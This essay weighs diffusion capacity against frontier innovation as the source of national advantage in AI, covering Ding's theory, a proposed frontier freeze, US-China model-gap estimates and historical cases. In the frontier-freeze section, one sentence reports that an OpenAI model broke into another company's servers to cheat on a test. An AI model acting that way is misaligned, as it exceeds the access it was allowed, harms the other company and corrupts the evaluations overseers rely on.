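# Diffusion capacity versus frontier innovation as the source of national advantage in AI

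## Inventing a technology and spreading it

Innovation capacity is a country's ability to be the first to introduce new products, processes or scientific advances. Diffusion capacity is its ability to spread a technology through its own economy, wherever the technology came from. Scholars disagree about which of the two makes a country powerful in the long run. This disagreement has become practical in artificial intelligence (AI), because American companies build the most capable systems while the Chinese government concentrates on getting AI used.

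A country can invent a technology and still fall well behind another in using it, as happened with the QR code, the square pattern that a phone camera reads. Engineers at the Japanese car-parts group Denso invented it in 1994 to track components. Some twenty years later, shoppers in China were scanning QR codes to pay for vegetables at street stalls. A ranking of countries by inventions would credit Japan, even though China would be well ahead in using the code for everyday payments.

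Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that countries rise by spreading certain technologies more widely than their rivals do, and that inventing them first matters less. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he acknowledges that countries good at inventing technologies are usually good at spreading them too. The country that pioneers a method has a head start in using it, and much of the know-how stays with the people who developed it. But how fast a country adopts new technology also depends on the skills of its workforce, its openness to trade and the institutions that carry technology from laboratories into firms. A country can be strong in these without being especially inventive, and latecomers sometimes adopt a technology faster than its pioneer.

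Ding cites an estimate that knowledge from abroad accounts for over 90 per cent of productivity improvements in high-income countries. Many of those countries are small, and a small country will get nearly all its new knowledge from abroad because nearly all inventors live there. The estimate is weaker evidence about the United States or China, which produce a large share of the world's inventions. A second study that Ding cites gives more direct evidence. It found that research spending and patenting rates tracked later changes in productivity less well than measures of how actively a country spreads information about new products and processes did.

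The distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it matters most for a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses in most industries and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and Sinica's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, a podcast interview with Ding, adds the internet and AI. A better jet engine mainly changes aviation, and its maker can collect much of the gain by selling engines. Electricity changed factories, kitchens and hospitals, but each needed its own wiring, machines and trained people before the gain appeared. Organisations that had no part in the invention did most of that work, so a country could excel at invention and still be poor at spreading the technology.

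### A halt at the frontier

The AI frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time. A frontier freeze would be an international agreement to stop training models more capable than a set limit, while existing models stay in use. No such agreement exists, but the idea entered ordinary politics in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies petitioned the US government to help "pace" the industry, after an OpenAI model had broken into another company's servers to cheat on a test. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reported the petition and added that the Chinese government had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. In December, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, backed a pause on the condition that it be a verifiable global freeze that includes China, according to *Anthropic CEO backs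 AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026).

A lead at the frontier is normally temporary, because rivals are training their next models too. A freeze could lock in the lead for as long as the freeze lasts, or longer. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argued that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore press for a mutual one. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted Chinese experts who regard American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as two ways of containing China. Some American statements give grounds for this suspicion. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was ahead. The same month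 Anthropic argued that America and its allies might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. Instead of a freeze, it proposed tighter controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones.

Everyone in this dispute assumes that the lead in models is worth holding or breaking. If national advantage comes mainly from spreading AI, that lead may be the wrong goal, or only part of the right one. A freeze would stop the training of better models, but hospitals could still adopt existing ones, and factories could still buy robots and reorganise around them. It is therefore unclear whether a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage or only one part of it, leaving the rest open to whichever country puts existing models to work fastest.

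### The two countries at the end of 2026

American laboratories lead in model capability and in the means of producing it. The research group Epoch AI finds that, by its own index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, puts the planned 2026 spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. On average, each American company's planned spending per year is about nine times Alibaba's. US export controls also keep China from getting the best AI chips. Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to human-level AI.

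According to Chan, Chinese policymakers have a different goal. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology and want it used in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, an aim they set out in a national policy called AI Plus. They also put heavy emphasis on robots and other AI-controlled machines. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they work on making models cheap to run, and they release many of them as open-weight models, which anyone may download and adapt. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they cost little and perform close to the frontier. Chan mentions that Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. By the definitions above, Airbnb's use of Qwen counts as Chinese innovation and American diffusion. AI Plus is evidence of what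 Beijing wants, but it is weak evidence of how far AI has spread in China.

### How large the gap in models is

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from about three to eight months, and one well-known report calls the gap "effectively closed". The assessments differ mostly because analysts measured different things at different times.

The smallest of the estimates in months is also the most recent. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each major open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. The leading model by 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2,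 scored 368. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew even though neither Kimi nor Fable 5.1 changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower's next release and then drops, so accurate estimates made a month apart can differ.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) arrived at a much larger figure. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, an estimate that Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported in May. The size of the gap depended on the tests used (CAISI, 2026). In DeepSeek's own published results, V4 appeared level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's suite, which includes non-public tests, it matched GPT-5, then about eight months old. On one public set of competition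 mathematics problems, V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Private tests prevent developers from fitting a model to the test questions, which can happen with public tests even unintentionally.

CAISI's next measurement of the lag, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), was lower. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In hacking skills it matched an American model from February, a lag of four months. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, particularly as the tests changed somewhat between them. Epoch AI's longer series gives an average lag of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, and all of CAISI's figures fall within that range.

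The claim that the gap has closed comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). It rests on Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points or 2.7 per cent. The percentage means little, because the zero of such a scale is arbitrary. The points do have a meaning. Arena's ratings resemble those in chess, and on the standard chess formula a lead of 39 points gives the stronger side an expected share of the votes of

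1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

Voters would therefore prefer the American model only about 56 times in 100. But the top American score had risen from 1,405 to 1,503 over the previous thirteen months, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point gap equals roughly five months of progress, which puts Stanford's figure in the middle of the others.

The votes also don't show how much models differ on hard tasks. On CAISI's scale, where 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, GPT-5.5 scored 460 points above DeepSeek V4, which gives it about twelve times the odds. Users will hardly notice the difference when they want a polite email rewritten, but they will when they want a large program rebuilt. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that a high rank on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the site.

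These numbers cover only released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the true gap would be wider if American laboratories have stronger models they have not released. His comparison also leaves out closed Chinese models, and including a strong one would narrow the gap between the countries. The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than three to eight months for public models.

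A lag in months is also hard to apply to a freeze on training. It measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, which makes sense only while both are advancing. Under a freeze, the same six-month lag could disappear within a year if the terms let the follower catch up to the limit, or it could become a fixed difference in what the two countries' models can do.

### The argument in four claims

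The case that a freeze would protect less of America's position than it seems to, and might even favour China, depends on four claims:

1. Diffusion decides economic power. Over decades, a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology through its economy than from inventing it first.
2. AI is a technology of that kind.
3. China spreads AI through its economy better than the United States does.
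4. A frontier freeze stops the training of better models and leaves diffusion running.

If all four claims hold, a freeze halts the contest that the United States is winning and lets the other one continue, to China's benefit. Each claim is plausible on its face, but someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, given the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure of all four (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

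The effects of a freeze also depend on which claim is wrong. If the fourth is wrong because companies cannot put AI to many of its uses until better models arrive, a freeze would slow adoption in both countries, and they would tend to keep their existing positions in both models and use. The third is harder to defend because Ding, whose work is the main support for the first, concluded in 2024 that China was markedly worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. If that is still true, and the United States is better than China at diffusion, a freeze could leave the Americans with their lead in models and let them extend their lead in use.

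The second claim would fail if AI were more like a decisive weapon than like electricity, or if the best models could speed up the development of their successors so much that a lead of a few months grew by itself. In either case, leading at the frontier would be worth more than any amount of adoption, and whoever led when a freeze began would hold the more important advantage. Unlike the other claims, the first concerns steam engines, machine tools and electric motors as much as AI, so historians can test it against two centuries of evidence.

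## Two theories of how technology makes a country powerful

The claim that diffusion decides economic power is a reply to the older leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating invention in a few new, fast-growing industries. The political scientists Robert Gilpin, George Modelski and William Thompson developed the best-known versions of that theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes another political scientist, Daniel Drezner, as writing that a great power has become the world's dominant state "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

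### Two chains of cause and effect

In leading-sector theory, firms in the country that makes a breakthrough build a new industry around it, and for a time no foreign firm can match them. They earn monopoly profits, which Ding (2021), in his doctoral thesis, puts at the centre of the mechanism. The profits pay for more research, which prolongs the lead, and taxes on the new industry help pay for armed forces. Modelski and Thompson stressed navies. Eventually foreigners learn the methods and the profits shrink. Gilpin saw this spread of technology abroad as one of the main reasons why dominant states decline. The next country to rise is the one whose inventors start the next such industry. The usual example of a leading sector is the German chemical industry in the late nineteenth century. In the 1980s, the same reasoning led American policymakers to fear that Japan would overtake the United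 States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors, as Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*.

Ding's diffusion theory starts later in a technology's life, when several countries have access to the same general-purpose technology and it matters little which of them invented it. At first the technology does little for any of them, because firms must buy complementary equipment, retrain workers and change how they operate. In a country with many engineers who can do this work, the technology reaches more industries and firms use it more heavily. Productivity then rises across most of the economy, usually decades after the invention. The country may grow only slightly faster than its rivals each year, but the difference compounds. An economy that grows half a percentage point faster than another for forty years gains about 22 per cent on it.

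| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Early, while the industry is new and has few competitors | Late, often decades after the invention |
| Where the advantage comes from | Inventing first and keeping rivals out | Spreading the technology further at home than rivals do |
| Which industries grow faster | A few new ones | Many, including old ones |
| Which skills matter most | Those of top researchers in the key industries | Those of a large number of ordinary engineers |

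The number of industries matters because most industries are small. To a first approximation, a productivity gain in one industry raises national output by the size of the gain times that industry's share of output. If chemicals make up 3 per cent of an economy and productivity in chemicals doubles, national output rises by about 3 per cent. A technology that raises productivity by only 10 per cent, but in industries making up 60 per cent of the economy, adds about 6 per cent. A defender of leading-sector theory could fairly object that this calculation leaves out profits on exports. The defender could also object that it leaves out the new products that chemicals make possible in other industries, but this supports much of Ding's argument, because chemicals then matter through their use across the economy.

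Drezner now accepts part of Ding's case. In a roundtable on Ding's book, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), he was persuaded that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors and too little to general-purpose technologies.

Ding himself limits his claim. In an interview with the think tank ECIPE (2025), he said that his book does not try to explain everything about Britain's rise, only how technology would have produced economic leadership if it was the driving force. In testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (2023), he said that it may be right to put invention first when judging prestige, control of supply chains and military power.

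Scholars disagree even about what counts as being ahead economically. David Kang, another member of the roundtable, argues that a great power needs a large economy. China has four times the American population, so its economy could match America's in size with a quarter of the output per person. Ding replies that size and efficiency should count together, and he cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, whose index multiplies a country's output by its output per person. On that index, China would match America only with half of America's output per person, when its total output would be twice America's. Diffusion matters on either measure, but less on Kang's, because a very large country can be fairly inefficient and still rank first.

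### Why the gains come late

The economic historian Paul David gave the classic account of the delay in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison's companies opened their first central power stations in 1882. By 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster.

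The layout of factories was largely responsible. A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and they had to place machines where the shafts could drive them rather than in the order of the work. When they first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but brought little other benefit.

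The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and put up cheaper single-storey buildings that no longer had to carry heavy shafting. But this required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories. David estimated that the spread of these motors could account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing's total factor productivity in the 1920s. Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the usual measure of what technology adds to growth.

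A five-year lead in electric motors in 1885 would have done little for a country's economy, because nearly all its factories still ran on shafts and belts. By the time the gains came, its rivals would also have had motors for years. This is the main reason Ding doubts the value of being first.

A long delay can even favour countries that start late. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a backward country can borrow technologies that others have developed and tested, and can build the most modern plants straight away. It also has fewer old factories to scrap. But he thought that to catch up, latecomers needed substitutes for what they lacked, such as the investment banks that financed industry in Germany and the state that did so in Russia.

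How long a new technology takes to raise productivity depends on what firms have to replace. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came in the 1990s. AI that runs on existing computers requires no new buildings, so it may not take the forty years that electrification did. But firms may still have to reorganise their work around AI, which was also the slow part of electrification.

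### Engineers and star scientists

Countries differ in how quickly they complete this reorganisation. Ding mainly attributes this to skill infrastructure, the education and training that enable many ordinary engineers to apply a general-purpose technology. This infrastructure took the form of evening lectures at British mechanics' institutes during the first industrial revolution and new computer science degrees at universities in the computer age. In the roundtable, Ding argues that both turned the know-how of a few specialists into something many people could learn.

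If national power comes from invention, exceptional scientists matter most, since one of them may make the breakthrough. But their results often spread abroad, because foreigners can read them in journals and patents. Fitting a motor to a particular loom, by contrast, has to be done at the loom. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) builds a similar distinction into a model of economic growth. Someone pays a cost once to bring a new production method into the country, and each producer then pays its own cost to find a use for it. A few brilliant people might be able to handle the first cost, but the second recurs in thousands of firms, so a country needs engineers in those firms to keep it down.

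Around 1900 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie told the owners of a steel company in Birmingham, Alabama, "You have all the elements, but you cannot make steel." Valencia Caicedo and Maloney (2020) open *Engineering Growth* with this remark, then test whether having more engineers made places richer. They compared the number of engineers in each US county in the 1880 census, and the patents granted there between 1890 and 1910, with incomes today. They controlled for literacy and the number of doctors and lawyers to separate the effect of engineers from that of education in general. Because prosperous places may also attract engineers, they also used an 1862 federal programme that founded colleges at sites chosen largely without regard to the demand for engineers.

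Counties with more engineers in 1880, by one standard deviation (a typical difference between counties), have incomes about 10 per cent higher today. The same difference in patents adds another 10 per cent. Valencia Caicedo and Maloney regard engineers mainly as a sign of the capacity to adopt technology, and patents as a sign of the capacity to invent it. Counties with more engineers also tended to adopt later technologies more widely, as Ding would expect. But the two effects on income are about the same size, so the study doesn't support the idea that adoption matters more than invention.

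Counties are also poorly suited to testing a theory about countries. Inventions cross county lines easily, which should make local inventors less valuable, yet the counties with more patents did better. Comparing countries is less precise, because their records of engineers differ, but it is closer to Ding's question. Argentina, Chile, Denmark, Sweden and the American South had similar incomes in 1900 but very different numbers of engineers, and those with more engineers generally became richer. In the published version of the study, Maloney and Valencia Caicedo (2022) estimate that engineers can explain about a quarter of the income divergence among the countries of the Americas.

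### Starting late and using little

A country can fall behind in diffusion by adopting a technology late (a long adoption lag) or by using it less than other countries do after adopting it (low intensity of use). Comin and Mestieri (2010) estimated both from data on 15 technologies and 166 countries.

Comin and Mestieri's method relies on the fact that curves of technology use over time have much the same shape in different countries. For telephone calls relative to the size of the economy, the curve lies further to the right in countries that started late and lower in countries that use telephones less. Rich countries buy more of most things, so heavy use could be a result of wealth. Comin and Mestieri therefore assumed that demand for a technology grows in proportion to income, and counted only the use that income does not explain. Measured this way, differences in intensity of use account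 for 44 per cent of the differences in income per person between countries. When they instead estimated the effect of income on demand from American data, the share was 52 per cent.

Their later study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), follows 25 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. On average, spinning spindles took 130 years after their invention to reach a country in the data, and the internet took six. These lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. Comin (2016) observes that by the time of the mobile phone, a new technology reached developed and developing countries within a few years of each other. But the gap in how intensively rich and poor countries used new technologies widened.

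These changes can explain much of the divergence in world incomes. The average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri's model reproduces about three-quarters of this increase. Late adoption and low intensity each account for half of the divergence that the model produces in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth century the gap in adoption times narrowed, and incomes would have converged if the gap in intensity had not widened.

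The model yields a formula for the long-run income gap between two groups of countries:

income ratio = exp(g × L + I ÷ 0.7)

Here g is the yearly growth in income that improving technology makes possible, L is the number of extra years the poorer group waits for each technology, and I is the gap in intensity, in logarithms. The figures for 1820 are 0.2 per cent, 42.5 years and 0.6, which make the West about 2.5 times as rich. Almost all of that gap comes from intensity. Waiting 42.5 years multiplied the gap by only 1.09, because technology was improving so slowly that old methods were nearly as good as new ones. Once growth reached 2 per cent a year, the same wait would in time multiply the gap by 2.3, because technology improved more during those years.

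The formula also allows a rough comparison for two advanced economies. At 2 per cent growth, a country that adopts every technology half a year late ends up about 1 per cent poorer, while one that uses every technology 10 per cent less intensively ends up about 14 per cent poorer. The American lead in AI models is roughly half a year, although a lag in building models need not mean an equal lag in using them. So at ordinary growth rates, a modest advantage in use outweighs the lead in models. Being early matters much more when technology improves faster. If AI raised growth to 20 per cent a year, half a year's delay would leave a country nearly 10 per cent poorer, much closer to the loss from less intensive use.

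These studies offer only limited support for Ding's theory. In Comin and Mestieri's model, new technologies simply appear, every country can draw on them, and no country earns anything by inventing them. The model can therefore compare the effects of late adoption and low use, but it can't show that either matters more than invention. Also, about two-thirds of the observations come from countries that were in the poorest third of the world in 2000, while Ding's theory is about a few great powers. Finally, the 2017 study doesn't try to explain why intensity of use diverged. It mentions missing roads, lack of credit and interest groups that hold a technology back as possible causes, and skill is just another possibility.

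The divergence may be less general than the study implies. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, updated the data and measured use mainly per person. They found strong convergence between countries in consumer technologies and partial convergence in production technologies. A country where most people carry a mobile phone may still have few modern machines in its factories, so consumer figures alone can make an economy look more advanced than it is.

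### How much rich countries owe to foreign inventions

If most of a country's useful knowledge comes from abroad, its own inventors can't be the main source of its growth. On this point, Ding cites *Technology spillover through trade and TFP convergence* (Madsen, 2007). Using 135 years of trade and productivity data for OECD countries, which are mostly rich, Madsen attributed 93 per cent of the past century's increase in total factor productivity to imports of knowledge.

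The 93 per cent figure is not a general rule for rich economies. Madsen reported in an earlier version of the paper that the benefit was very unevenly distributed among the countries, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. Unel (2006), in *R&D Spillovers Through Trade in a Panel of OECD Industries*, found that domestic research contributed most to productivity growth from 1973 to 1994. Both results may be right for their own data, because Unel followed industries over two decades and Madsen followed countries over more than a century.

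Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen (2000), in *Mapping The Two Faces Of R&D*, complicate the distinction between invention and diffusion. They studied industries in 13 OECD countries after 1970. Doing their own research helped industries that were behind the best in the world catch up, apparently because firms that do research better understand what others have discovered. Skilled workers also helped, while trade played a smaller part. Spending on research therefore builds some diffusion capacity along with innovation capacity. A country that cut its research to concentrate on adoption might become worse at adoption.

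### Recognising the right technology in time

Drezner's main objection to diffusion theory is that it works only in hindsight. He argues in the roundtable that the theory is little help in thinking about the present if nobody can tell which technologies are general-purpose before they have transformed the economy. The theory also risks being circular, because a historian could call a technology general-purpose because it spread everywhere, and then explain growth by the fact that it spread.

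Historians can avoid this circularity. If they agree that electricity was such a technology, the label applies to every country. They still have to find out which country spread it furthest and whether that country then grew fastest, and the answers could show that the theory is wrong. But choosing the technology takes judgement even after two centuries. Ding's *Research* page lists the steam engine among the standard examples, yet in an interview with The Wire China he names cheap iron, which made early machinery possible, as the key technology in Britain's rise. There may be good reasons for preferring iron, but they would have been hard for a British minister to identify in 1780.

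Ding replies that researchers can identify general-purpose technologies before their full effects appear, though not with perfect precision. He cites a measure by the economist Sergio Petralia that counts how many technological classes are represented among the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary. Patents that mention electric motors, for instance, would range from mining to kitchen appliances.

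Petralia's measure partly answers this, because it needs no productivity figures and so governments can use it as an early warning, decades before the gains arrive. But it captures only how widely inventors try to apply a technology, not how much the technology will keep improving or whether firms will find it worth buying. Inventors also have an incentive to mention fashionable technologies in their patents. The measure would deserve most trust if, using only the patents of the time, it ranked electricity or computing above other promising technologies that turned out to matter less. Without such a record, a government that builds its education system around one technology still takes a considerable risk.

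### Institutions that look good because they worked

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, also in the roundtable, object that Ding infers which institutions are effective from the countries that succeeded. They would like to know in advance what distinguishes a good training system from a bad one. Ding concedes that he does not specify this, but answers that these institutions had a constant function, which was to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge.

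That answer makes the theory hard to disprove. If a country with many technical schools falls behind, a defender can always say that the schools failed to perform the function. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring skills before the outcome is known, as Maloney and Valencia Caicedo did with the engineers of 1880. Ding's book also includes a statistical test, across a wider group of countries, of the relationship between training in software engineering and the spread of computers. Such evidence supports the advice to train many engineers. It is less helpful on how to train them, and the theory gives a government little guidance in choosing between evening classes and new university departments.

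Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers so quickly. An AI system can write some of the software that a firm needs in order to use AI, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. The more of this engineering AI does, the less a shortage of engineers matters, and the better the chance that countries with weak skill infrastructure can keep up. Access to capable models and enough computing power to run them (inference compute) would matter more. People who know the business would still have to decide what to change, so the need for skills might shift from engineers to managers rather than disappear.

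### The missing politics

Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics. Governments appear to make no choices and face no trade-offs, even though a new technology creates losers who may resist it. Wei and Solingen cite the attempts by the Trump administration and Congress to block renewable energy as a current example. Drezner thinks the long delay makes the problem worse, because even a far-sighted politician has little reason to act if a country's rise begins decades before anyone can see it.

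In his reply, Ding supplies part of the political explanation that his theory lacked. The benefits of diffusion are spread thinly across many firms and workers, few of whom will lobby for it, while subsidies for a leading industry go to a small group that knows exactly what it stands to gain. This is a plausible reason why governments favour leading industries, but it applies to all governments, so it doesn't show why some do better than others. Ding raises the possibility that decentralised systems of science and education respond faster when the demand for skills changes. China's AI Plus, a diffusion policy issued by the central government, will be a useful test of this idea.

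Ding addresses politicians' short time horizons by pointing to the training programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which he considers a long-term investment in skills if the government carries them out in full. That condition weakens the example, and his stronger argument is that leaders can at least use the theory to avoid mistakes, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. He says his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers, and that acting on the answer is the job of policymakers.

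That is a fair defence against the charge that the theory is hard to use, since an explanation can be true and inconvenient, but it doesn't address the possibility that politics is part of the explanation. A country might have trained many engineers because its government was open to new industries and could overcome those who opposed them. The same government might also have kept markets open and built railways. In that case, the engineers would deserve only part of the credit for growth, and a country that copied the training without the politics would gain less from it. To separate the two effects, historians need cases in which a country lacked broad engineering skills but had good institutions of other kinds or a strong record of invention.

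## What the industrial revolutions and the Soviet case show

The historical evidence for diffusion theory comes mostly from four contests. Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands in the first industrial revolution, and the United States overtook Britain and stayed ahead of Germany in the second. The United States later held off the Soviet Union in the Cold War and Japan in the computer age. Ding argues that the winner in each contest had spread an important technology further than its rivals, even though some rivals had more impressive inventions or new industries. But the winners were rarely poor inventors, and each victory has at least one other plausible cause.

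### Britain and mechanisation

In ChinaTalk's 2023 interview *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding argues that Britain industrialised faster than its rivals because iron machinery gradually spread through its whole economy, and that cotton gets too much of the credit. Cotton is the obvious leading sector of the first industrial revolution because British mills took over spinning from hand workers within a generation and sold much of their output abroad.

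France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs of the time, as Ding points out in The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024). Britain's advantage was that the people who worked with machines had, on average, a better grasp of applied mechanics. For example, Louis-Nicolas Robert, who worked at a mill near Paris, patented a machine in 1799 that made paper in a continuous sheet, but it did not work well. The design went to England, where the Fourdrinier brothers, London stationers, paid the engineer Bryan Donkin to make it reliable. The brothers went bankrupt, but British mills kept buying the machine.

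Britain also produced major inventions that spread at home. Thomas Newcomen and James Watt developed the steam engine, Richard Arkwright developed the water-powered spinning frame, and Henry Cort developed a cheaper way to make wrought iron. Because Britain was strong in both invention and diffusion, its rise can't show which mattered more. The comparison with France supports the narrower conclusion that producing major inventions was not enough.

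The timing suits Ding's theory fairly well. British income per head grew by well under 1 per cent a year until about 1830, long after the famous inventions, and faster afterwards. But historians still disagree about where the early growth came from. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley concluded that a few industries, including cotton, accounted for most of the productivity gains while much of the economy changed little. Their account is closer to leading-sector theory. Peter Temin objected in 1997 that Britain also exported a wide range of other manufactured goods, which would be surprising if productivity in those industries had stood still. Crafts and Harley defended their estimates.

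Robert Allen, another economic historian, attributes Britain's lead to prices. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so a machine that burned coal to save labour could pay for itself in Lancashire but lose money in France. On this account, French mill owners who didn't buy the machines were making a sensible decision, and better engineers would not have changed their minds. The two explanations are partly compatible, since Britain still needed people who could build and repair the machines that high wages made profitable. But if Allen is right, Britain adopted more machines partly because they were more profitable there, and not only because it had a greater capacity for diffusion.

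### The United States, Germany and Britain before 1914

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the best chemists and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Five Germans won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry between 1901 and 1914, compared with one American. American universities sent their best chemistry students to Germany for doctorates. A follower of leading-sector theory would have expected Germany to take Britain's place.

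The United States overtook Britain in income per head, while Germany narrowed the gap with Britain but fell further behind the United States. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that American income per head was about 77 per cent of Britain's in 1870, passed it soon after 1900 and was 8 per cent higher by 1913. Over the same period, German income per head rose from 58 to 74 per cent of the British level but fell from 75 to 69 per cent of the American level. Germany grew only about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly than the United States, a difference small enough to have many possible causes.

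Ding's explanation is the spread of interchangeable manufacturing. Parts made with hand tools differed slightly, so workers had to file each one to fit. Specialised machine tools cut metal parts similar enough to assemble with little or no fitting. Gunmakers developed much of the method. Sewing machines and bicycles also consist of small metal parts, so the same kinds of tools could make them, and toolmakers could sell a solution developed for one industry to the next.

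In ChinaTalk, Ding attributes the faster American spread to closer ties between leading research institutions, entrepreneurs and engineers, and to a practical style of mechanical engineering taught nationwide. He partly credits the land-grant colleges, the 1862 federal programme that Valencia Caicedo and Maloney used to study the effect of engineers on incomes.

Something similar happened in chemicals. Wei and Solingen, in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, summarise Ding's view that Germany had the star scientists while the United States applied basic chemical processes in many industries. American universities made chemical engineering a separate discipline, and its teachers came to treat production as a series of common steps such as distilling, filtering and drying. An engineer who could design a distillation column could work in refining oil or making alcohol. Most of this came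 too late to explain how the United States overtook Britain around 1900, though it may help explain why the lead lasted.

The machine-tool explanation also has a problem with timing. In a 1998 article, Stephen Broadberry compared labour productivity in Britain and the United States sector by sector. American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones in the 1870s, and the ratio was much the same on the eve of the First World War. The United States overtook Britain mainly because workers left agriculture and because productivity in services improved. Interchangeable manufacturing may explain why American factories were so productive, but an advantage that hardly changed can't explain why the whole economy overtook Britain's. Ding could answer that machines helped in other sectors too, for instance by reducing the number of farmhands needed for the harvest. That would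 broaden the case for diffusion but make it harder to tie to machine tools.

Market size and natural resources are the main rival explanations. A machine that makes thousands of identical parts is worth buying only if the owner can sell thousands of products, and by 1913 the United States had nearly 100 million people in a single market without internal tariffs. It was also the world's largest producer of coal, iron ore, copper and oil, and the historian Gavin Wright found that American manufactured exports relied heavily on such resources. An American firm would therefore have had more reason to mechanise than a German one, even if their engineers were equally good.

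The Nobel count also understates American inventiveness. The United States won one chemistry prize, but it also had Thomas Edison, Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers. Its rise is good evidence that a country can become the leading economy without leading in science, but much weaker evidence that it can do so without being good at invention.

### Japan and the computer

By the 1980s Japanese firms led the world in consumer electronics and in important semiconductor components. In a poll late in the decade, more Americans named Japan than the Soviet Union as a threat to national security. Ding says in The New Bazaar that Japan started at about 30 per cent of American productivity and at one point came within 5 per cent of it. In ChinaTalk he puts the peak at about 90 per cent, measured by total factor productivity. Either way, Japan then stopped catching up, and after 1995 American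 output per hour grew about twice as fast as in the previous two decades.

According to Ding, Japan led in making electronics but fell behind in using computers. Its best export industries excelled, but its services, which could have benefited greatly from computers, lagged. He traces this to a shortage of software engineers. Japan's education ministry set the software curriculum and built up a few centres of excellence, whereas American universities designed their own courses and many more of them taught software. The United States also drew on immigrants, while Japan was comparatively closed to foreign talent.

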